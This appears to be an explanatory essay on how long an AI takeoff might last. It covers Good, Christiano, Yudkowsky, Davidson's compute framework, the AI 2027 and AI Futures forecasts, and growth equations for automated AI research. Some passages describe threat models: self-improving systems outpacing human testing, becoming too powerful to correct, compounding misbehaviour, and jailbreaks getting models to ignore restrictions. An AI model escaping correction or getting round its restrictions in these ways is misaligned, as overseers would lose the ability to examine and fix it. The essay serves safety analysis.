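# Fast versus slow AI takeoff: can developers go slowly enough to keep a self-improving system aligned?

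## What do "fast" and "slow" takeoff mean, and why does the speed matter?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them, largely by speeding up the research that produces their successors. Guesses about its length range from hours to decades, and some people expect no takeoff at all. The length matters for safety because developers need time to find and fix the faults in each new generation of systems.

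### Good's argument

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

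Good wanted this to happen because he thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built within the twentieth century. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Retellings often leave out that condition, though Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes it.

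Good's argument is weakest in its claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not follow if good ideas become harder to find as research advances, or if progress stalls for lack of something intelligent machines can't supply, such as chips for experiments. Even if Good was right that each machine would design a better one, his reasoning doesn't establish how quickly this would happen. The process could take a month or fifty years.

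### When it starts, how long it lasts, whether it jumps

How long a takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it begins (which people in the field call "timelines") and how smoothly AI progresses along the way. Any combination is possible. One person could expect AI to match human researchers in 2028 and then take ten years to far surpass them, while another could expect AI to match them in 2060 and far surpass them within weeks.

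The words "fast" and "slow" have caused confusion. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, popularised "slow takeoff" in 2018 for a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm, as opposed to a breakthrough in a small group. Many readers took "slow" to mean "late". Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, objected to the term because a smooth takeoff might well arrive sooner, since AI would be feeding into AI research from early on, and proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published exchange between the two, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the sharp view, called a similar claim of Christiano's disingenuous because people who believe in slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to be further from the present day. The two sides were measuring from different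 points. For a given arrival date of superhuman AI, a smooth takeoff brings large effects earlier, but people who expect a smooth takeoff often don't assume the same date as those who expect a sharp one.

Even when "fast" and "slow" refer only to duration, their meanings have changed. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as summarised by the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. In the sense that matters for present-day institutions, a slow takeoff takes several years and has large, visible effects before its steepest part. A fast takeoff takes between hours and about a year, too short for legislatures and regulators to react in their usual way.

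Definitions also differ on when takeoff starts and ends. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, says the classic definition is the time from artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board) to superintelligence, but notes that both terms are imprecise. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead measures from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Two forecasts of a three-year takeoff may therefore cover different stages of AI progress.

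### How smooth progress can be very fast

Suppose each generation of AI systems improves on the last by the same amount. The first improvement takes 12 months, and each later one takes 30 percent less time than the one before because the newer systems do more of the work. The intervals are then 12 months, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1, 2.9, 2.0 and so on. The first five improvements take about 33 months, and the next five take less than six. Half of the total gain from these ten improvements therefore arrives in the last seventh of the time, even though no generation is a bigger advance than its predecessor. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away but you still wouldn't want to ski down.

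Real intervals are not guaranteed to shrink like this. One reason they might is that training an AI model takes an enormous amount of calculation, called training compute, and once training ends, the same chips can run a great many copies of the model.

Davidson (2023), in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, estimates how many tasks GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could work on at once using the chips that trained it. He takes an outside estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for the training and assumes that it lasted four months, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Producing one token, a fragment of a word, takes roughly 10¹² operations, so the chips could produce about three million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 tasks at once at ten tokens per second each. A successor with ten times the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on ten times the data,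 would need a hundred times the compute to train but only ten times as much to run, so its training chips could handle ten times as many tasks at once. After two such steps, the number would reach tens of millions. If that model were as good at AI research as an average OpenAI researcher, the company's research workforce would grow from hundreds to tens of millions, a factor of about 100,000.

The scaling rule was a simplifying assumption, and a workforce 100,000 times larger would not make progress 100,000 times faster. Researchers get in each other's way, and they need chips for their experiments. For the same reasons, research uplift, the factor by which AI raises researchers' useful output, is larger than the resulting speed-up in overall progress. Davidson says the size of the speed-up is hard to know. But the calculation does show that ordinary, predictable scaling could enormously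 expand research labour without any sudden insight.

Models improve through better algorithms as well as more chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic improvements cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so a company that uses ten times the compute with algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. A software intelligence explosion would occur if AI researchers could keep progress accelerating through better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. This possibility worries people most because it wouldn't require building more chip factories first.

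### Christiano's test, and what it misses

Christiano defined takeoff speed in terms of world output, so that anyone could check afterwards whether a takeoff was slow or fast. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles; otherwise it is fast. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins, or any takeoff in a growing economy would count as slow.

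World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, the figure Christiano starts from, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year would require 100 percent. So even Christiano's slow takeoff is far outside modern experience, and a fast one would be stranger still. AI Impacts looked for times when gross world product doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found them only before 3000 BC, which excludes the Industrial Revolution.

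But world output may be the wrong thing to watch. Yudkowsky expects it to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, because regulation and slow adoption keep even very useful systems from raising it noticeably. He grants that every powerful AI will have a slightly weaker precursor, but denies that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the impact. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) adds that people could lose the ability to steer events before growth picks up at all. Its example is that most of the Americas had come under European rule by 1700, when world output still seemed to be on its old path. After a commenter replied with population figures suggesting that growth was already fast by the standards of the time, Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought. His main point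 still holds, because political or military power and economic growth may depend on different abilities, with different delays.

The test's result also depends heavily on how fast AI output grows. In a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, one reader supposes that AI can substitute perfectly for human work and that its output triples every year. Total output then doubles in the year when AI output rises from the human level to three times that level. In the four years before that, AI output rises from almost nothing to the human level, which, with a little growth in human output, also doubles the total. The takeoff therefore barely counts as slow. If AI output more than tripled each year, the takeoff would count as fast, even if the technology had improved gradually.

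### Capabilities and effects

Davidson's slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* make explicit the distinction behind these objections. Capabilities takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level. Impact takeoff speed, which Christiano's test measures, is how quickly AI's effects on the world grow over the same period.

AI can improve much faster than the world outside the laboratory changes. On the fast view Cotra describes, AI speeds up its own development for some months and produces vastly superhuman systems while physical technology hardly changes. New machines and materials then arrive in a rush. On the slow view, this self-improvement needs robots and chip factories as well as software, so people outside the laboratory see the change coming, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects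 most sceptics of AI risk expect neither, and think automated science would speed research up modestly or merely keep it from stagnating. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, allows for very fast progress inside the laboratory and slow change outside it. More intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or make an election happen sooner.

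For safety work, the speed of capability gains matters before the speed of economic change, because a developer has to deal with a new model as soon as training ends. Much of that happens out of public view during internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. Anthropic's charts, for instance, mark internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release. If a model's most consequential use is helping to build the next one, that use can begin before customers or regulators have seen the model.

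### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help more. Writers disagree about how strong this feedback must be to count. According to a note by two of the economics paper's co-authors at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, some people, including Elon Musk, use the term whenever a model's abilities help make better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes Clark since distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which AI builds its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies see a compounding speed-up in their own productivity. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026)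 requires each system to help produce a successor that can make further gains with fewer resources, and requires this to continue along a sequence of systems.

The confusion does harm because automation and acceleration can happen separately. Progress could slow down even after AI took over all of the research, if each discovery were harder than the last. It could also accelerate for years while people still chose the experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid using the term in a technical sense and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI keeps speeding up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute.

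The term also does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how the loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" then refers to and doubts that the loop closes. He compares a system fed only on its own output to a microphone held up to its loudspeaker.

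### Two lengths of time

Alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and society intend, has so far relied heavily on trial and error. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. When users find one, the developer can patch it in the next version. A slow takeoff might let developers keep working this way. In a fast takeoff, a system could become too powerful to modify safely before a fix was ready, so developers would need to have the fix in advance. Favaro and Clark also warn that the rare misbehaviour in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood.

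The speed of a takeoff can therefore be judged by comparing the interval between generations of models with the time people need to test, understand and correct each generation. If a developer needs four months for its safety work on each model, then with the shrinking intervals from the earlier example, it keeps up through the fourth interval, which lasts 4.1 months, but falls more than a month behind in the fifth. By the tenth, a new generation arrives about every two weeks, and models that nobody has properly examined are building their successors, which have not been examined at all.

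AI may speed up the testing as well as the research, and Davidson's hope for a long final stretch rests partly on using very capable AI to help with alignment. Developers can also lengthen the interval by pacing (limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development) or pausing (temporarily stopping training or some class of research). How long one company can wait depends on its lead, the time it is ahead of its nearest rival.

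## How long do the rival forecasts say a takeoff will last?

Forecasts of a takeoff's length range from weeks to more than a decade. At first people defended them mostly with analogies from evolution and economic history. Since 2023 several researchers have built numerical models, which make the assumptions easier to inspect, though many of their inputs are still guesses.

### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump

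In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff in a long series of blog posts. The posts by Yudkowsky and Hanson later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for an AI shooting up to superintelligence.)

Yudkowsky relied heavily on the example of human evolution. Natural selection did not speed up while our ancestors were evolving, yet it produced a species that could do things no other animal could. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) explains that one development can open the way to others, so that steady pressure leads to what looks like a jump. Farming, for instance, produced surpluses and cities, which allowed some people to specialise. Yudkowsky suspected that the step from a hundred farmers who occasionally ponder a subject to one lifelong specialist was bigger than the step from one hunter-gatherer who occasionally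 ponders it to the hundred farmers.

An AI project could likewise achieve little for years because it lacked one or two components, then improve abruptly once someone supplied them. A few crucial optimisations or the capture of an important resource might be enough to cause the jump, even without self-improvement.

In 2023, one defender of fast takeoff suggested that the missing component might be the ability to repeatedly invent a new concept, learn it permanently and build on it without going astray. On this view, language models are very good at recombining ideas from their training data but can't do this reliably. A system that could might keep working things out indefinitely. The engineering difference between a loop that breaks down after a few rounds and one that never does could be small.

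Self-redesign would make the jump steeper. Human knowledge helps people make more discoveries, but their brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago. An AI that rewrites itself also gets better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky argued that people could keep up with this process only if its returns diminished at just the right rate. If they diminished faster, progress would stall, and if they diminished more slowly, it would become too fast to follow. He thought the returns were unlikely to fall in the narrow range in between.

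That last step is open to doubt, because a project can add chips while its software improves. Extra chips can keep progress going at a moderate pace even when self-improvement alone would gradually stop. When forecasters later added growing compute to a numerical model, both very fast and very slow takeoffs became less likely.

### Hanson's and Christiano's case for continuity

Hanson doubted that one project would leave everybody else behind, though he did not deny that growth could become extremely fast. He thought progress comes from many small innovations in different places, which firms copy, buy and sell. A project with a slightly better AI would still depend on outsiders for most of its improvements, and its rivals would soon benefit from the ones it made. Hanson also thought that intelligence depended largely on having a lot of knowledge, and he admired Cyc, a project whose staff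 wrote down common-sense facts by hand.

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues more generally that somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of something first, because it is easier to build. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would bring growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great, so the incredibly intelligent AI would arrive in a world that its predecessors had already transformed.

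Christiano also answered the argument from evolution. He argued that chimpanzees were not selected for being good at science or engineering, so their being hopeless at both is weak evidence about a slightly subhuman AI whose developers want it to do useful work. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out that developers could aim at usefulness for years and still lack a component that makes most of the difference.

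Neither side was certain. Christiano once put the chance of a slow takeoff at 70 percent, while Kokotajlo, who later led work on several of the numerical forecasts, put it at 30 percent.

### What each side expected to see first

The two views differ most about the years before AI surpasses people. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a slow takeoff as one in which people can test how systems slightly below human level behave, governments have time to get involved, and the outcome emerges from the usual muddled competition between states and large companies. It describes a fast takeoff as one that comes with little warning, while most people still think transformative AI is far away.

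The years up to 2026 look more like the first description. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, notes in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. The chief executives of the leading companies had also given warning by predicting human-level AI within a few years.

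Christiano tried in 2023 to quantify how much this should count. Suppose the slow view implies that AI will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, while the fast view implies that a takeoff is equally likely to begin within each factor of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. Revenue of $1 billion is two of the six factors of ten along that range. Under the fast view, the chance of getting that far without a takeoff was two thirds, so the odds in favour of the slow view are multiplied by 1.5. By the end of 2025 the leading AI companies were earning roughly $20 billion a year, which raises the multiplier to about 2.2. At $100 billion it would be 3.

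So even by Christiano's own calculation, this revenue is fairly modest evidence. Some defenders of the fast view reject the calculation because they never made a prediction about chatbots and coding tools, which they regard as a different kind of system from the one that will take off. Christiano answers that if chatbots and coding tools transform the world first, the takeoff was slow. That is fair, but AI hasn't transformed the world economy yet, so either side could still be right about what comes next.

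The record on Hanson's points is mixed. Modern models do draw on an enormous stock of human knowledge, as Hanson expected, but they learn it through general training methods rather than from facts entered by hand. No company has pulled far ahead of the others so far. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Tadepalli (2026) admits having dismissed Google DeepMind as a contender before its new models did very well on benchmarks in the autumn of 2026. Tadepalli takes this as evidence against the idea that whoever automates research first locks in a lead, but allows that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

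In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. If that happened and world output then doubled in a single year, the takeoff would be fast by the test Christiano proposed in 2018, because output would not have completed a four-year doubling first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that apart from the timing, this is close to the world Christiano might have described a decade earlier.

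### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) estimates how steep a continuous takeoff would be, assuming that AI improves smoothly as effective compute grows. The calculation starts from a guess at how much compute it would take to train AI that could readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Davidson's median guess was 10³⁶ operations, using 2020 algorithms.

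Davidson's best guess was that this system, "100%-AI", needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as "20%-AI", which could readily do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks. The length of the takeoff depends on how quickly developers can cover this gap. If effective compute grows fivefold each year, developers would need about 5.7 years, and if it grows a hundredfold each year, they would need two. Davidson expected growth of more than fivefold a year and thought a hundredfold possible.

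The framework estimates the growth rate with equations from the economics of innovation, in which research spending improves chips and algorithms but each improvement takes more research than the last. Davidson expected spending to climb steeply once AI could do a fifth of cognitive tasks, because such AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. At the time, annual spending was only around $100 billion on chip research and around $20 billion on AI software research.

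AI also does some of the research itself. Davidson cautiously guessed that by the time AI could do 20 percent of tasks in the wider economy, it would have automated 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research, speeding that research up by a factor of about 1.3. A more aggressive guess was 40 percent and a factor of 1.8. The speedup grows as automation spreads, and in the simulations this feedback shortened the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

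Davidson ended up with a 25 percent chance that the step from 20%-AI to 100%-AI would take less than a year, a 50 percent chance of less than three years, and an 80 percent chance of less than ten. Going from there to superintelligence would probably take less than a year more, unless people chose to go slower, which Davidson said they definitely should.

The forecast depends heavily on the 10,000-fold gap, and the evidence for that gap is thin. The human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's. An AI model three times larger, trained on correspondingly more data, needs about ten times the compute. If chimpanzees couldn't do 20 percent of human tasks even after training, the gap might be only tenfold.

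On the other hand, machines often take over much of a job using methods that don't bring them close to doing the rest. Most people worked in agriculture in 1700, and we may have since automated over 80 percent of the cognitive tasks people did then without coming close to building machines that can do everything. AI's peculiar strengths, such as memorising huge amounts of information, might let it automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks long before it could automate all of them.

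The forecast also depends on the interval chosen. When Davidson measured from AI that could do 20 percent of *AI research* tasks to AI that could do all of them, the chance of finishing in under three years fell from 50 to 30 percent. It fell because AI research is likely to be automated earlier than the rest of the economy, so this interval starts sooner, when AI is contributing less.

With Davidson's settings, the framework put human-level AI around 2040. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed, and with newer data the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The takeoff also gets shorter if training requires less computation. When Davidson lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 10³¹, the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year rose from 25 to 40 percent.

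### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fast takeoff almost month by month. The story is based on a set of forecasts, including the *Takeoff Forecast*, which estimates how long people would need to make each advance without AI and then divides that time by the speed-up AI would provide.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast estimated that human researchers would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than the best human. With AI making progress 25 times as fast at the start of this period, the 19 years would shrink to about nine months. The multiplier then rises towards 250, which shortens the period further, and the median dates for the two milestones were only four months apart, in July and November 2027. The forecast put superintelligence at every cognitive task in April 2028. The AI 2027 scenario moved a little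 faster at the end and reached that milestone in December 2027.

These estimates were very uncertain. The 80 percent range for the 19-year estimate was 2.3 to 380 years. The estimate for the next step, to superintelligence, was 95 years of human work, with a range of 2.4 to a million years.

*AI 2027* is named for the year its authors considered most likely, but their medians were later because the distribution had a long tail. Many readers took the title as a flat prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 by publication, and the other authors' medians ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as an example of an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

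### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the same group released a more elaborate model, the AI Futures Model. Its inputs include the leading company's compute for training and experiments, the number of its human researchers, and how productive AI makes them. The model tracks two skills, coding ability and "research taste". Coding ability determines how quickly a company can carry out experiments. Research taste is the ability to choose good research directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results.

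The model runs through a series of milestones:

- **Automated coder:** an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** an AI with the research taste of the best human researcher, which makes all human AI researchers obsolete.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher:** an AI that is further ahead of the best human researcher than the best is ahead of the median one, by a factor of two.
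- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Superintelligence:** an AI that is further ahead of the best humans than they are ahead of the median professional, again by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first version of the model estimated when an automated coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's measurements of "time horizon", the length of coding task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of a month would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years. The forecast also depends heavily on how time horizons grow. Kokotajlo's version of the model gave 2029 if their growth rate itself increased, and 2034 if it stayed constant.

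After the automated coder arrives, research taste largely determines the speed of the takeoff. Better taste gets more progress out of each experiment, which helps to produce AI with better taste, but good ideas also become harder to find. With the median settings chosen by Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, the second effect is stronger. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20 percent longer than the one before. *AI 2027* assumed that each would take about 30 percent less time. Ten doublings would take about 26 times as long as the first one at the newer rate, but only about 3.2 times as long at the *AI 2027* rate.

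Growing compute and better coding make the actual takeoff faster than this. Lifland was also very unsure about taste. The doublings got shorter in 38 percent of simulations. Some runs went from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration faded until the company acquired more chips.

After adjusting the model's output for things it left out, Lifland forecast a 30 percent chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 60 percent chance of doing so in under three years. The model alone gave 43 percent for under three years. Lifland raised that figure mainly because the model did not account for AI's potential to automate chip design and manufacturing, and the economy more generally.

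The new model also put the start of the takeoff later. With median settings, the forecast date for the superhuman coder of *AI 2027* moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The older model had not properly accounted for diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had exaggerated the speed-up. Slower expected growth in compute and staff added about a year, as did counting experiment compute as a limit on progress. The rest came from revised guesses for other settings, mostly to do with time horizons.

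Most of the change came from fixing the model, and relatively little from new evidence about AI, but news coverage presented it as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence and quoted Kokotajlo as saying things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

### How the forecast moved in 2026

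The dates then began to move earlier. In the spring, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a simpler way of estimating when the automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. On those assumptions, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030.

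The August revision also made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the model had been letting companies benefit from new algorithms immediately, even though they have to train a new AI first. Halstead suspected that real research has other unavoidable delays like this, and so assumed a 25 percent chance that the step from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI must take at least six months.

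Much of the remaining disagreement comes from a single guess about how quickly AI's research taste improves. In a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland said that Kokotajlo's median for this rate was 3.0 and his own was 2.1. With Kokotajlo's settings, going from automated coder to superintelligence takes one year. Changing only the rate to 2.1 increases that to 1.75 years.

The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by then. The whole team now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate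 slowdown, and put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

They reached 2027 in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste along a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027. When they kept only the runs of the old model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. Extrapolating employees' reports of their own productivity, however, gave mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on evidence from the same company over the same few months, so they are less independent than they look.

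In nineteen months, the group's central estimates had gone from the late 2020s to the early 2030s and back to 2027. Forecasters should revise their estimates often when the evidence changes. But the state of the world in November was so unlikely according to the group's model that the model can't be a very reliable guide to what happens a year later, and the group would probably agree. The group had begun looking for what went wrong with the model but hadn't reached firm conclusions.

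Forecasters disagree most about what happens after AI research is automated. Tadepalli notes that METR's findings cover only AI research. People who expect a long takeoff often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think that top-level performance in other fields requires things like collecting data in those fields. Faster progress at Anthropic doesn't show that they are wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are starting to treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

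In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both agree that even a 20 percent chance is high enough for the world to need a plan.

### Cotra's two paths

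Most of these forecasts cover both when AI will automate research and what will happen afterwards. Writing on Planned Obsolescence in 2026, Cotra separates the two questions by supposing that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the pace humans set before then, those fields would make in each calendar year.

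On the fast path, where AI needs only software to improve itself, progress stays close to its normal pace for some months, and then scientific fields make centuries of progress within months, weeks or even days. On the slow path, progress speeds up more gradually, starting before AI can do all of the science. Cotra notes that people who expect the slow path usually also expect a later start, so using 2028 for both is artificial. Still, the comparison shows that the same forecast for automated research can lead to very different amounts of warning.

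It also shows why the difference matters to governments. If a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country could impose its will on all the others. A slowdown could give governments a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before they have to cope with that of 2200.

### The forecasts side by side

The intervals in the table overlap, so the forecaster with the shortest duration isn't necessarily the most aggressive. For instance, Davidson's three-year interval ends where his "less than a year" interval begins. The durations in the last two rows are measured from November 2026 rather than from a milestone.

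| Forecast | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy | AI could do 100% | 25% chance of under 1 year, 50% under 3, 80% under 10 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of AI research tasks | AI could do 100% | 10% chance of under 1 year, 30% under 3, 70% under 10 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 100% of cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Probably under 1 year |
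| AI 2027, April 2025 | Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligence | 9 months between median dates; 4 months in the story |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's adjusted view, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% under 3 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's settings, 2026 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 1 year |
| Fast path on Planned Obsolescence, 2026 | AI research fully automated | Vastly superhuman AI | Months |
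| Slow path on Planned Obsolescence, 2026 | Science fully automated | Physical technology transformed beyond recognition | A few years |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance of under 14 months |
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel, November 2026 | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About a 1 in 3 chance of under 1 year |

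## When does automated AI research keep accelerating by itself?

If AI takes over AI research, progress will probably speed up at once because the new workforce will be so large. Progress will keep speeding up only if the extra research done by better AI more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### The growth equation

Most attempts to work this out start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it relates two quantities. S is the quality of AI software, scaled so that S doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful AI work. R is the research effort that goes into improving the software. The growth rate of S is proportional to

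R^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding research effort speeds up progress. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each time the software's quality doubles, a team of constant size improves it about 24 percent more slowly.

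As long as people do the research, a better product doesn't automatically mean more researchers, so a team of fixed size makes slower progress over time. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate.

Full automation changes this because the software now does the research. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good does twice as much research, so R grows in proportion to S. Replacing R with S makes the growth rate proportional to S^λ × S^(−β), or S^(λ−β). As the software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as λ/β > 1, where λ/β is the "returns to software research".

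Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes three months, and λ is 0.6. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. This ratio is 0.87 if β is 0.4 and 1.15 if β is 0.8.

| | β = 0.4 (ratio 1.5) | β = 0.8 (ratio 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2nd doubling | 2.6 months | 3.4 months |
| 6th doubling | 1.5 months | 6 months |
| 11th doubling | 3 weeks | 12 months |
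| Time for the first ten | 17 months | 5 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. When β is 0.8, they take only five years, even though progress keeps slowing. By one common estimate, algorithms have recently been tripling in efficiency each year, and at that pace a thousandfold improvement would take a little over six years. But from the eighth doubling onwards, the automated researchers would make slower progress than human researchers have recently made, though the humans had growing staffs and a growing supply of chips.

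The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, and their difference determines how sharply. If λ were 0.06 and β 0.04, the ratio would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take only about 1 percent less time than the last.

### Why software never becomes infinitely good

When β is 0.4, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 23 months. Taken literally, the equation implies that the software becomes infinitely good by the end of that period, which mathematicians call a singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) compares the equation to exponential growth, which often describes the early part of a process well even though the process later levels off.

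The acceleration would stop if software reached a limit on how good it can get. No algorithm will ever make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how far away the limit is by comparing AI with people. They suppose that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes about 10²⁸ operations, while a person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that AI could become between a hundred and a million times more efficient before it learned as efficiently as people do. They add four to ten factors of ten for better data and better learning algorithms than the brain's, for a total of six to sixteen factors of ten.

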